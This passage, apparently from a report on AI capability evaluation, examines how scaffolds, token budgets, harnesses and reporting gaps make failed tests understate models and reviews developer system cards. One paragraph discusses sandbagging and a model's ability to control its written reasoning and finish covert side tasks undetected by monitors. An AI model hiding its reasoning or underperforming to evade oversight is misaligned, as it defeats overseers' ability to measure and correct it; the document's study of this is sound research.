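None of these changes comes close to explaining the 53-task gap between 26 and 79. One reason may be that the components can compensate for each other, so that an agent with fewer turns still succeeds if it has better software. Another is that Turtayev and colleagues left the two most likely causes in place. They never removed the written reasoning, which they considered their most important improvement, and never cut the number of attempts to one.

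The researchers also worried that the models had seen the exercises during training. An agent built on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes submitted the answer to a different task when it got stuck. When the researchers asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those answers took only one or two turns, which the researchers saw as a sign that the tasks were easy. They could not determine whether the models had seen the exercises, but thought part of the benchmark was probably in the training data.

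Dropping all nine tasks would still leave at least 72 solved out of 76. That doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can memorize how to solve an exercise without memorizing the answer. But GPT-4o had memorized the same material when it solved 26 tasks as when it solved 79, so if that material included solutions, the first protocol failed to elicit those too. Contamination is a bigger problem for using the 79 to predict how GPT-4o would do on exercises that weren't in its training data.

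Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, reported a similar gain across a full set of 100 tasks and measured the effect of changing the model separately. Their framework raised the number solved from 39 to 73, and switching to OpenAI's o1 then added 11. They had first found that models could usually pick the right technique from a list but struggled to come up with it for a given situation, so the framework gives the model relevant technical notes as well as better tools. For a claim about misuse, such notes belong in the strategy set only if the actor in question could assemble a similar collection.

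### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The models in those re-tests are long out of date, but the same problem still occurs. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need, so 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

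ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness (scaffold) and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Each is the best result across six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
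| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At equal effort, the model scored 36 to 81 points higher with the adapter than with the Standard harness, and the adapter cost less at every level. Even with no reasoning effort, the model with the adapter scored far above the 62.7% it reached with the Standard harness at the top setting. Evaluators who had only the Standard harness could have tried all six effort levels, seen the score climb, and concluded that they had pushed the model about as far as it would go.

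The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations into summaries.

OpenAI had already explained why this might matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers described watching an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, play with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest entries. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher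 score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scores to rely on. ARC Prize compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, the Standard harness, and believes that a future system with human-level generality should succeed with it. OpenAI argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and that evaluators should use the settings developers use in real products. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* sides more with ARC Prize, because an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model.

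Both scores measure the same model's success with different strategies, and which one to use depends on the claim. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its own coverage. For a claim about what Astra cannot do, however, the higher score is the relevant one. According to TNW, the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, so it belongs in the strategy set of anyone with ordinary paid access.

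### Larger budgets for the same model

Evaluators also limit how long a model can work on a task, often by capping the tokens it can read and write in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested the effect of raising this cap and described the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and models released since November 2025 gained more than older ones.

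At the 50-million-token limit, those longer runs cost about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Evaluators' total bill is large because they pay for many tasks and repeats, but an attacker with one target could easily afford runs of this length.

Even so, AISI measures its main trend in cyber capability with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The trend tracks the length, in human working time, of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A fixed cap keeps models comparable, much as the Standard harness does, but it leaves out successes that appear only after 10 million tokens.

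McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold, and compared scores at the usual published budget with scores at a larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
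| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

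The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins nearly as large as the gains, which suggests that some models gained much more than others. The FrontierMath average is also based on only 12 problems.

The small gains in software need careful reading, because the usual token budgets there were already large and were increased only modestly. AISI reports that performance on TerminalBench rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but by only 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million. The gain from a re-test therefore depends heavily on the token budget of the earlier test.

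In the same experiments, the models could also submit more than one answer. This raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with software feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it.

The 9 points reflect generous scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. A user who can't recognise the correct answer therefore wouldn't get the full benefit. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

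### When more elicitation gained little

HealthBench is the clearest case in which a larger budget barely helped. A 625-fold increase raised the score by only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same token budget into ten separate attempts and took the best, the share of conversations with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. Taking the best of ten would raise that share for almost any model whose answers vary, so the increase is weak evidence of hidden medical skill. It does show that a flat curve for one kind of effort is a poor guide to the effect of other kinds.

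Splitting the same number of tokens across more attempts can lower a score. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long attempt that used the same total number of tokens, probably because the problems need sustained work.

Turtayev and colleagues also tried a more complex agent on the tasks their system had not solved. At each step it proposed five actions, tried all of them from the same starting point, and continued with the two that looked most promising. This tree search did better than the original benchmark's agent but no better than their simpler agent, and repeated attempts with the simpler agent worked better. Since only four tasks remained unsolved, the tree search had little room to improve on the best score.

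Naptime didn't help every model. With 20 attempts on the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% with Naptime and 19% with the original prompt. With one attempt on the repaired memory corruption tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 22% with Naptime and 27% without it. Glazunov and Brand explained that to benefit, a model has to chain several tool calls correctly, which smaller models often fail to do.

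That explanation was incomplete. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, scored 26% on buffer overflow with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand noticed that their prompt, like Meta's, never mentioned that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. They added one sentence saying so, and the score rose to 72%. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in the same way but reported no test of it. If they had stopped at 26%, Flash would have seemed to have little room for improvement. A re-test that finds no gain, like the original test, shows only that the model failed under a particular protocol.

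### Which re-tests get published

Published re-tests may overstate how often better elicitation produces a large gain, because a team that raises a score from 5% to 100% is more likely to publish than one that spends a month on better scaffolds and gains two points. Suppose 100 teams re-test low scores, and ten of them find a gain of more than 40 points. If all ten publish and only one in ten of the others does, readers will see 19 re-tests, and more than half of those will report a large gain, although only 10% of all the re-tests found one.

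Teams also choose which low scores to challenge. Glazunov and Brand picked a test that barred the model from reasoning or using tools, and they had good reason to expect that the model could do better. Results from such a test don't carry over to evaluations by people who have already worked on elicitation for months.

Selection also happens within a re-test, when a team tries many designs and reports the best. If 20 designs each had an even chance of solving each of 85 tasks, the best would typically score about 60% by luck alone. Turtayev and colleagues improved their agent over several weeks while reading its logs from the same tasks on which they reported its score, so their 95% probably overstates its ability somewhat. Luck of this size cannot raise the number of solved tasks from 26 to 79, but it could easily account for a gain of a few points. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka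 Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves.

A company that wants to show that its model is harmless has reason to stop searching for better elicitation strategies while the score is low. The same company may also advertise that model, which gives it reason to keep searching until the score is high.

The re-tests therefore prove that large elicitation gaps exist in ordinary models, because a reproducible success still counts however many failed attempts went unpublished. They don't show how large a gap typically is. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose the evaluations and the amount of extra effort in advance, then report every result. McFadyen and colleagues came fairly close by using one procedure for every benchmark and reporting small gains as well as large ones. But they chose difficult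 benchmarks and used a single simple scaffold, so their figures leave out whatever a better scaffold or fine-tuning would have added.

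## Audits of how evaluations are reported

Glazunov and Brand could improve on Meta's security tests because Meta had described its protocol. They saw that the prompt left the model no room to reason, and they changed it. Somebody who reads only that language models fail at a task can't identify such a flaw. Several researchers have reviewed large numbers of papers and company documents to find out what evaluators disclose about their protocols and what they conclude from their results.

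Auditors can look for conclusions that go beyond the tests, or for missing details that readers would need to notice such conclusions. Counting missing details shows how easily "the model failed under this protocol" could turn into "the model cannot do this", but not how often people make that mistake.

### Conclusions about AI in general

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audits published tests of language models on applied tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303. A DeepSeek language model then selected 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. Medicine was the largest field. They estimate that the search found only about 60% of the relevant papers on two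 broad topics, but the papers it missed were similar on most measures to those it found.

The DeepSeek model also classified each title and abstract by whether the conclusion was about the tested model or about AI as a category. To check it, the two researchers labelled a sample. The model flagged about 75% of the abstracts they had labelled as generalising to AI as a category, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. It flagged about 42% of all abstracts. Because it missed more than it wrongly added, Gringras and Salahshoor corrected this figure upward to 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The corrected figure would be 50.2% using only one researcher's labels and 58.6% using only the other's.

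The audit gives the example of an invented clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". That conclusion generalizes from one model to all models, and from one way of asking to every way. The 52.5% figure counts only the generalization to AI in general. If the abstract had said that GPT-4o mini cannot diagnose patients, the audit would have counted the claim as specific to the model, even though the study had tried only one strategy.

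The 52.5% figure also includes favourable conclusions, such as "AI shows promise in tutoring". These can be too broad as well, but one model that tutors well is enough to show that some AI system can do it, while "AI cannot tutor" would require every model to fail with every strategy. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of papers that infer inability from failed trials.

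Another of their measures comes closer. It counts papers that meet three conditions at once:

- The tested model was well behind the best one available.
- The elicitation was basic, or the paper did not say whether the model had reasoning or tools.
- The abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general, and the study had no human comparison.

In the four fields where Gringras and Salahshoor expected a human comparison, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing comparison is enough to meet the third. Even the stricter count doesn't separate weak elicitation from poor reporting, because a study that used excellent tools but didn't report them would meet the second condition.

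### Details missing from papers

The researchers could also retrieve the full text of 4,766 of the papers, about a quarter. The table shows how many of these papers stated various details of the test. The figures for reasoning and tools cover only papers whose main model had those features.

| Detail | Share of full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
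| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on, and only 21.2% of full texts did. The full-text figure is more worrying because careful readers would look for the setting in the methods section. These figures measure only missing information. A paper may draw a modest conclusion or claim far too much whether or not it reports its settings.

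The 71.9% for prompting is probably less reassuring than it looks, because it counts any description of the strategy. A reader of "We used zero-shot prompting" learns that the prompt had no solved examples, but not what it said. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of those papers, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. Two teams that got different results from the same model would need these details among the first things to compare.

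### Nine developer disclosures

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and looked for the numbers needed to calculate a confidence bound. Only one reported result gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful outputs. None gave enough information to tell how much the trials depended on one another.

This count supports few conclusions. Kaur calls the review preliminary, reports it in a single sentence and leaves the full audit to a separate publication. Readers can't turn "only one" into a rate without knowing how many results the nine documents contained. Nine documents are also too few to describe the industry, particularly if they include old ones.

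Kaur's example from one of the nine, Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, shows why exact counts may not be enough. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and found four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Treating this as 4 out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If it counted every prompt with at least one harmful response, between 4 and 20 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of them.

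Settling that question would improve the estimate for those 328 prompts but provide no information about prompts that Anthropic did not try. Kaur's review is therefore about missing statistics, and a developer could supply all of them and still write that a model "cannot" do a task after testing only one strategy.

### What an outdated model does and does not show

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap between the models that researchers test and the best ones available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

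The direction of the gap is far more certain than its size, which depends heavily on the evaluation date, and most papers omit that date. When a paper gave no date, the researchers assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a suitable score, the median was 3.52, but those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers are much more likely than coding researchers to give a date.

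Gringras and Salahshoor did not re-run any of the evaluations. They stress that a result from an older model isn't necessarily wrong, since a newer model with better elicitation might fail the same task. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier, which would be expected if outdated models caused much of the pessimism. They found no clear difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This doesn't rule out weak elicitation as a cause of negative results, because the index ranks models and does not measure how well each study elicited their capabilities.

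To illustrate how elicitation losses might accumulate, the researchers started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. They applied nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools and scaffolding, and estimated what fraction of the score would remain after each. Multiplying the nine fractions gives 0.123, which would reduce the score to 9.9%.

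It would be a mistake to read this as an elicitation gap of 71 points, because four of the nine fractions come from comparisons between different models. The figure for reasoning compares Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, and the figure for tools compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other two, for product tier and scaffolding, also involve a change of model generation. Together these four account for most of the fall:

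$$0.90 \times 0.88 \times 0.53 \times 0.69 \approx 0.29$$

The remaining five fractions multiply to about 0.42, which would leave a score of about 34%. Even that figure is rough, because the researchers estimated those fractions from the closest published tests they could find.

Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the losses are independent. But one part of a strategy can make up for the lack of another, as may have happened with Turtayev and colleagues' agent. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge both problems and present the calculation only as an illustration. The re-tests that kept the same model are much better evidence of how large an elicitation gap can be.

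### What companies promise about elicitation

An evaluator who wants to say what a misuser cannot do with a model has to try at least as hard as that misuser would. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined whether these policies address this requirement. They did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria.

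One criterion was whether the company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of threat actors. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods but gave no specific quantities. Five companies scored zero.

Scores on related criteria were lower. Stelling and colleagues looked for an account of how later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, could change a model's capabilities. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as elicitation becoming cheaper. A company that ignores such changes might correctly conclude that an amateur can't elicit a capability, then keep relying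 on that conclusion after a better scaffold becomes free to download.

The scores involve a good deal of judgement. On the seven-level scale (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%), the difference between 75% and 90% is roughly that between "substantial" and "comprehensive" detail. One researcher scored the elicitation criteria, two others reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers saw the first scores, their agreement doesn't show how closely independent scorers would have matched. The team published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

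A large difference in scores, such as 0% against 75%, probably reflects a real difference between documents. But a company can earn a high score by making a written commitment, even if its elicitation is poor. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Their assessment therefore shows which companies have publicly accepted that a test should match the strategies available to an attacker, but not how often companies overstate what a failed test shows.

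These commitments have started to matter legally. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a company had broken a promise to test with fine-tuning and a stated budget than a promise to use "appropriate" elicitation.

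### Two proposed reporting standards

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test existing models. They reviewed earlier guidelines for medical AI research, including those for clinical trials and diagnostic accuracy, and found that none covers all the settings that determine how a model performs. Kaur proposes a 22-field template for tests in which red teams found nothing harmful. The table groups the checklist items and template fields by the information they provide.

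| Information | VERSIO-AI | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, product tier and reason for choosing it | One form per model |
| Access and date | Provider, access method, dates | – |
| Reasoning | On or off, amount of effort | – |
| Tools and scaffold | Tools, retrieval, agent software, number of turns | – |
| Prompts | Prompting strategy | Type of procedure, such as a fixed list or an adaptive campaign |
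| Sampling | Decoding settings, runs per question | Responses per prompt |
| Threat model | – | Type of harm and threat model |
| Comparison | Human or other comparator | – |
| Counts | – | What counts as a trial, number of trials, number of harmful results |
| Uncertainty | – | Correlation between trials, effective sample size, confidence bounds, statistical power |
| Weight of a failure | – | Success rates on a positive control and on an acceptable model, likelihood ratio |
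| Other prompts | – | Results with reworded prompts and new types of attack, similarity to prompts in real use |
| Conclusion | Scope of the claim, agreement with the evidence | Evidence required, strongest claim supported, whether the harm may be too rare to rule out by testing |

Suppose the evaluators in the web-server example complete both. On the VERSIO-AI checklist, they state the model version, the reasoning setting, the program that let the model type commands, the single prompt and the temperature. A reader can then see that the evaluators tried only one strategy and, if the temperature was 0 and the server never changed, that the 300 trials were effectively a single trial.

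Evaluators who see no successes in 300 trials enter those figures on Kaur's template, along with an upper bound of 0.99%. The template has no field for the prompt, tools or scaffold, so readers learn how precise the result is but not which elicitation strategy it applies to. The entries for correlation, effective sample size and power would only refine the estimate for that strategy.

Three parts of Kaur's template do more than improve the statistics. The threat model indicates which strategies the claim should cover. The success rate on a positive control lets the reader judge how much evidence a failed test provides. The results with reworded prompts and new attacks provide some evidence about similar strategies. VERSIO-AI has no equivalent, so a reader who had only the completed checklist could reconstruct the test but would not know how likely it was to detect the capability.

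Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject papers outright if they omit any of three core items: the exact model version, the scope of the claim and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that two sentences would cover all three. Their separate specification for the checklist uses the model version and evaluation date instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The three-item minimum would be easy to adopt, but it leaves out tools, scaffolds and prompts. GPT-6 Astra scored 36 to 81 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another at the same reasoning effort, yet reports of the two tests could have had identical entries for all three items.

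Some important details have no entry of their own in either proposal:

- **How the evaluators scored success.** Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's memory corruption tests.
- **Whether they tried fine-tuning, and on how many examples.** Fine-tuning on a single demonstration recovered abilities that many hours of prompting had missed in the auditing game.
- **Which strategies they tried and dropped.** A report of one failed strategy could follow an afternoon's work or the last of 50 attempts over several months, and the longer search would be much stronger evidence of inability.

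Gringras and Salahshoor describe another checklist, by Baltes and colleagues (2025), for software engineering research that uses language models. One of its eight items covers prompts and logs. Complete logs would help most in reconstructing an evaluation, because they record what the evaluators ran, including the failed attempts. Developers may have good reason not to publish logs from evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but they could show them to an outside auditor.

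Kaur also recommends that evaluators register their sampling strategy and decision rules before they begin. Readers could then compare the final report with the plan to see whether the evaluators stopped early or left something out. Registration works better for a fixed list of prompts than for an expert who chooses each step after seeing the last response. For the expert, evaluators could register time, tools and budget instead.

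Neither proposal has been shown to change how people report evaluations. Gringras and Salahshoor have opened VERSIO-AI for public comment and plan to repeat their audit in 2028. The medical audit they cite gives some reason to expect uneven compliance, since almost every paper named the model version but about half left out the prompt.

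## What developers' reports tested and concluded

Audits can count missing details across many documents, but only a close reading of individual reports can show how one set of tests led to one conclusion. AI companies publish a system card or model card with most major models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. They compare the results with thresholds, the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards under the company's safety framework.

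Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels".

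The table below covers six findings. Two are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A third is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The finding for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, uses results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The GPT-6 Astra finding is from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The last row combines OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) with *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues.

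| Model and risk | What the testers tried | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, new chemical or biological weapons | Tests run by people and automated tests | Reached CB-1 | "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", held "with some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.1, influence campaigns | A version without safeguards, acting on simulated people | Score in the range associated with the threshold | "inconclusive" |
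| Opus 5.5, cyberattacks | Anthropic's internal set of cyber tests | Matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every reported test | "no indication" that it can develop novel offensive capabilities |
| Mythos 5.2, new chemical or biological weapons | Teams working with the model on two research scenarios | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Not CB-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks (7 August 2026) | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Significant advances | "cannot rule out" Critical |
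| gpt-oss-120b, biology and cyberattacks | Further training on dangerous tasks, with web browsing or coding tools | Scored below OpenAI's o3 | "did not reach High capability" |

Anthropic's summaries of the Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 findings don't give a number of attempts or a token limit, and neither does the abstract by Wallace and colleagues. Such details belong more naturally in technical sections, but someone who reads only the summary won't know how hard the testers tried.

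### Four kinds of conclusion

The narrowest conclusion is that a model did not succeed in these tests. An example is "No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility." Anyone with the reports and the marking scheme could check this, and it does not cover other teams or tools. A developer who writes it has to defend only its own records and scoring.

The weight of a "no evidence" finding depends on how likely the search was to detect the behavior if it was there. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. The same summary reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, finding nothing is less reassuring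 for this model than it would have been for an earlier one.

A developer who writes "we cannot rule out" a capability claims neither that the model has it nor that the model lacks it. Taken literally, the phrase applies to almost any model and capability, because failed trials never exclude every untried strategy. It is informative only if the developer reserves it for cases where the evidence has made the capability a serious possibility. OpenAI seems to have used it this way for Astra, tying the statement to results from the previous few days and to the views of experts. Less than four weeks later, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The phrase also creates an expectation that the developer will take precautions in case the capability is real, since otherwise the admission has no practical effect.

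The broadest conclusion is that a model lacks a capability or has not crossed a threshold. Both are claims about the best strategy in some strategy set, but a model can have much of a capability and still be below a threshold. Anthropic, for example, accepts that Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons, and denies only that it could replace the experts needed for new ones. A developer who reports that a model is below a threshold therefore has to define the threshold and say which people the claim covers and what resources they have. The developer also takes responsibility for leaving out any safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required.

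Anthropic writes that it will "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. This wording describes how the company will act on its evidence, and the decision could remain reasonable even if somebody later found a strategy that elicited CB-2 capabilities.

### Why test scores don't settle a threshold

Thresholds usually describe real-world effects, such as replacing scarce experts, that no safe test can measure directly, so testers have to use substitutes. For the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.1 included designing RNA sequences and predicting how well the shells of a virus used in gene therapy would package their contents. Someone then has to judge what success or failure on such tasks implies about developing a weapon.

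The harm is hard to estimate as well. In its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro (2025), Google DeepMind says it looked for scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe harm, using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the resulting estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or empirical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most. A company could hardly turn such estimates into a pass mark without obscuring how much they depend on judgement.

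Expert judgement has the weakness that outsiders can't tell what would have changed it. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not count as CB-2, but complains that Anthropic collects data and then goes by "vibes", and asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. This criticism is fair, and a company could meet it without adopting a single pass mark. It could list in advance the failures it considers disqualifying, then say which ones a new model has overcome. Anthropic did something similar when it wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

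In the influence test, judgement overrode the score. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The use of simulated people is a good reason to doubt that the score would carry over to real people. Saturation is a weaker reason, because a saturated test stops distinguishing between strong models, which does not suggest that any of them is weak. Both problems would have applied to a low score too, so a consistent evaluator would not have taken a low score as proof of safety.

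On its threshold for AI research, Anthropic wrote that it believed internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its overall rate of progress in AI research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits of METR's statistical model gave at least 2.

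"Probably less than double" and "we cannot rule out double" are both reasonable conclusions from those figures, but they lead to different decisions. If the share of fits roughly indicates the probability, there was about a one-in-three chance that the acceleration had reached the threshold, which is high for a threshold meant to trigger precautions. thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

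METR's estimate was for a different, newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. The threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A claim of "has not crossed the threshold" can therefore depend on a forecast as well as on tests of the model being released.

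### How a conclusion loses its scope

A result starts out attached to one model, one protocol and one budget. Each time somebody summarises it, some of those details can disappear.

The test protocol is often the first detail that a summary drops. Anthropic summarises the evidence on Opus 5.5 by saying "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities", after noting that the model did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. The words "no indication" limit the claim to what Anthropic saw. But the summary leaves out which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and whether the testers fine-tuned it. Anyone who restated the sentence as "Opus 5.5 can't develop new attacks" would be making a claim about every elicitation strategy, and nothing in the summary would alert them to the difference.

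A test's time limit is easy to overlook because the capability threshold usually doesn't include one. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said that they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the teams had 16 hours, as the question to participants implies, the low feasibility scores show what they could do in about two working days, whereas a group developing a weapon could take months.

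The teams also reported significant problems with the software. Anthropic noted that these did not necessarily reflect the model's capability, and could come from particular products and the way the model used tools. This is a specific reason to suspect an elicitation gap, since better software might raise the scores without any change to the model. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation was, and better software would be less likely to fix those.

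Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, but the section on evaluations describes it as having "no safeguards". Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A low score on a dangerous task could therefore include refusals, which would be weak evidence about ability. To remove that ambiguity, Anthropic has a separate "helpful-only" version, which it used in the influence test. It also promises to state which version it tested in each part of the card.

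A conclusion about one model can also carry over to another. Anthropic's case that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 relies partly on its similarity to Mythos 5.1, whose weaknesses it mostly shares. This is sensible if the earlier tests measured real weaknesses. But if they missed something in Mythos 5.1, similar tests could miss the same thing in Opus 5.5, so the second result adds less evidence than an independent one would. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR reports that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was the RNA design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2026 with an earlier model. Reusing tests makes models easier to compare, but it also repeats any gaps in the tests.

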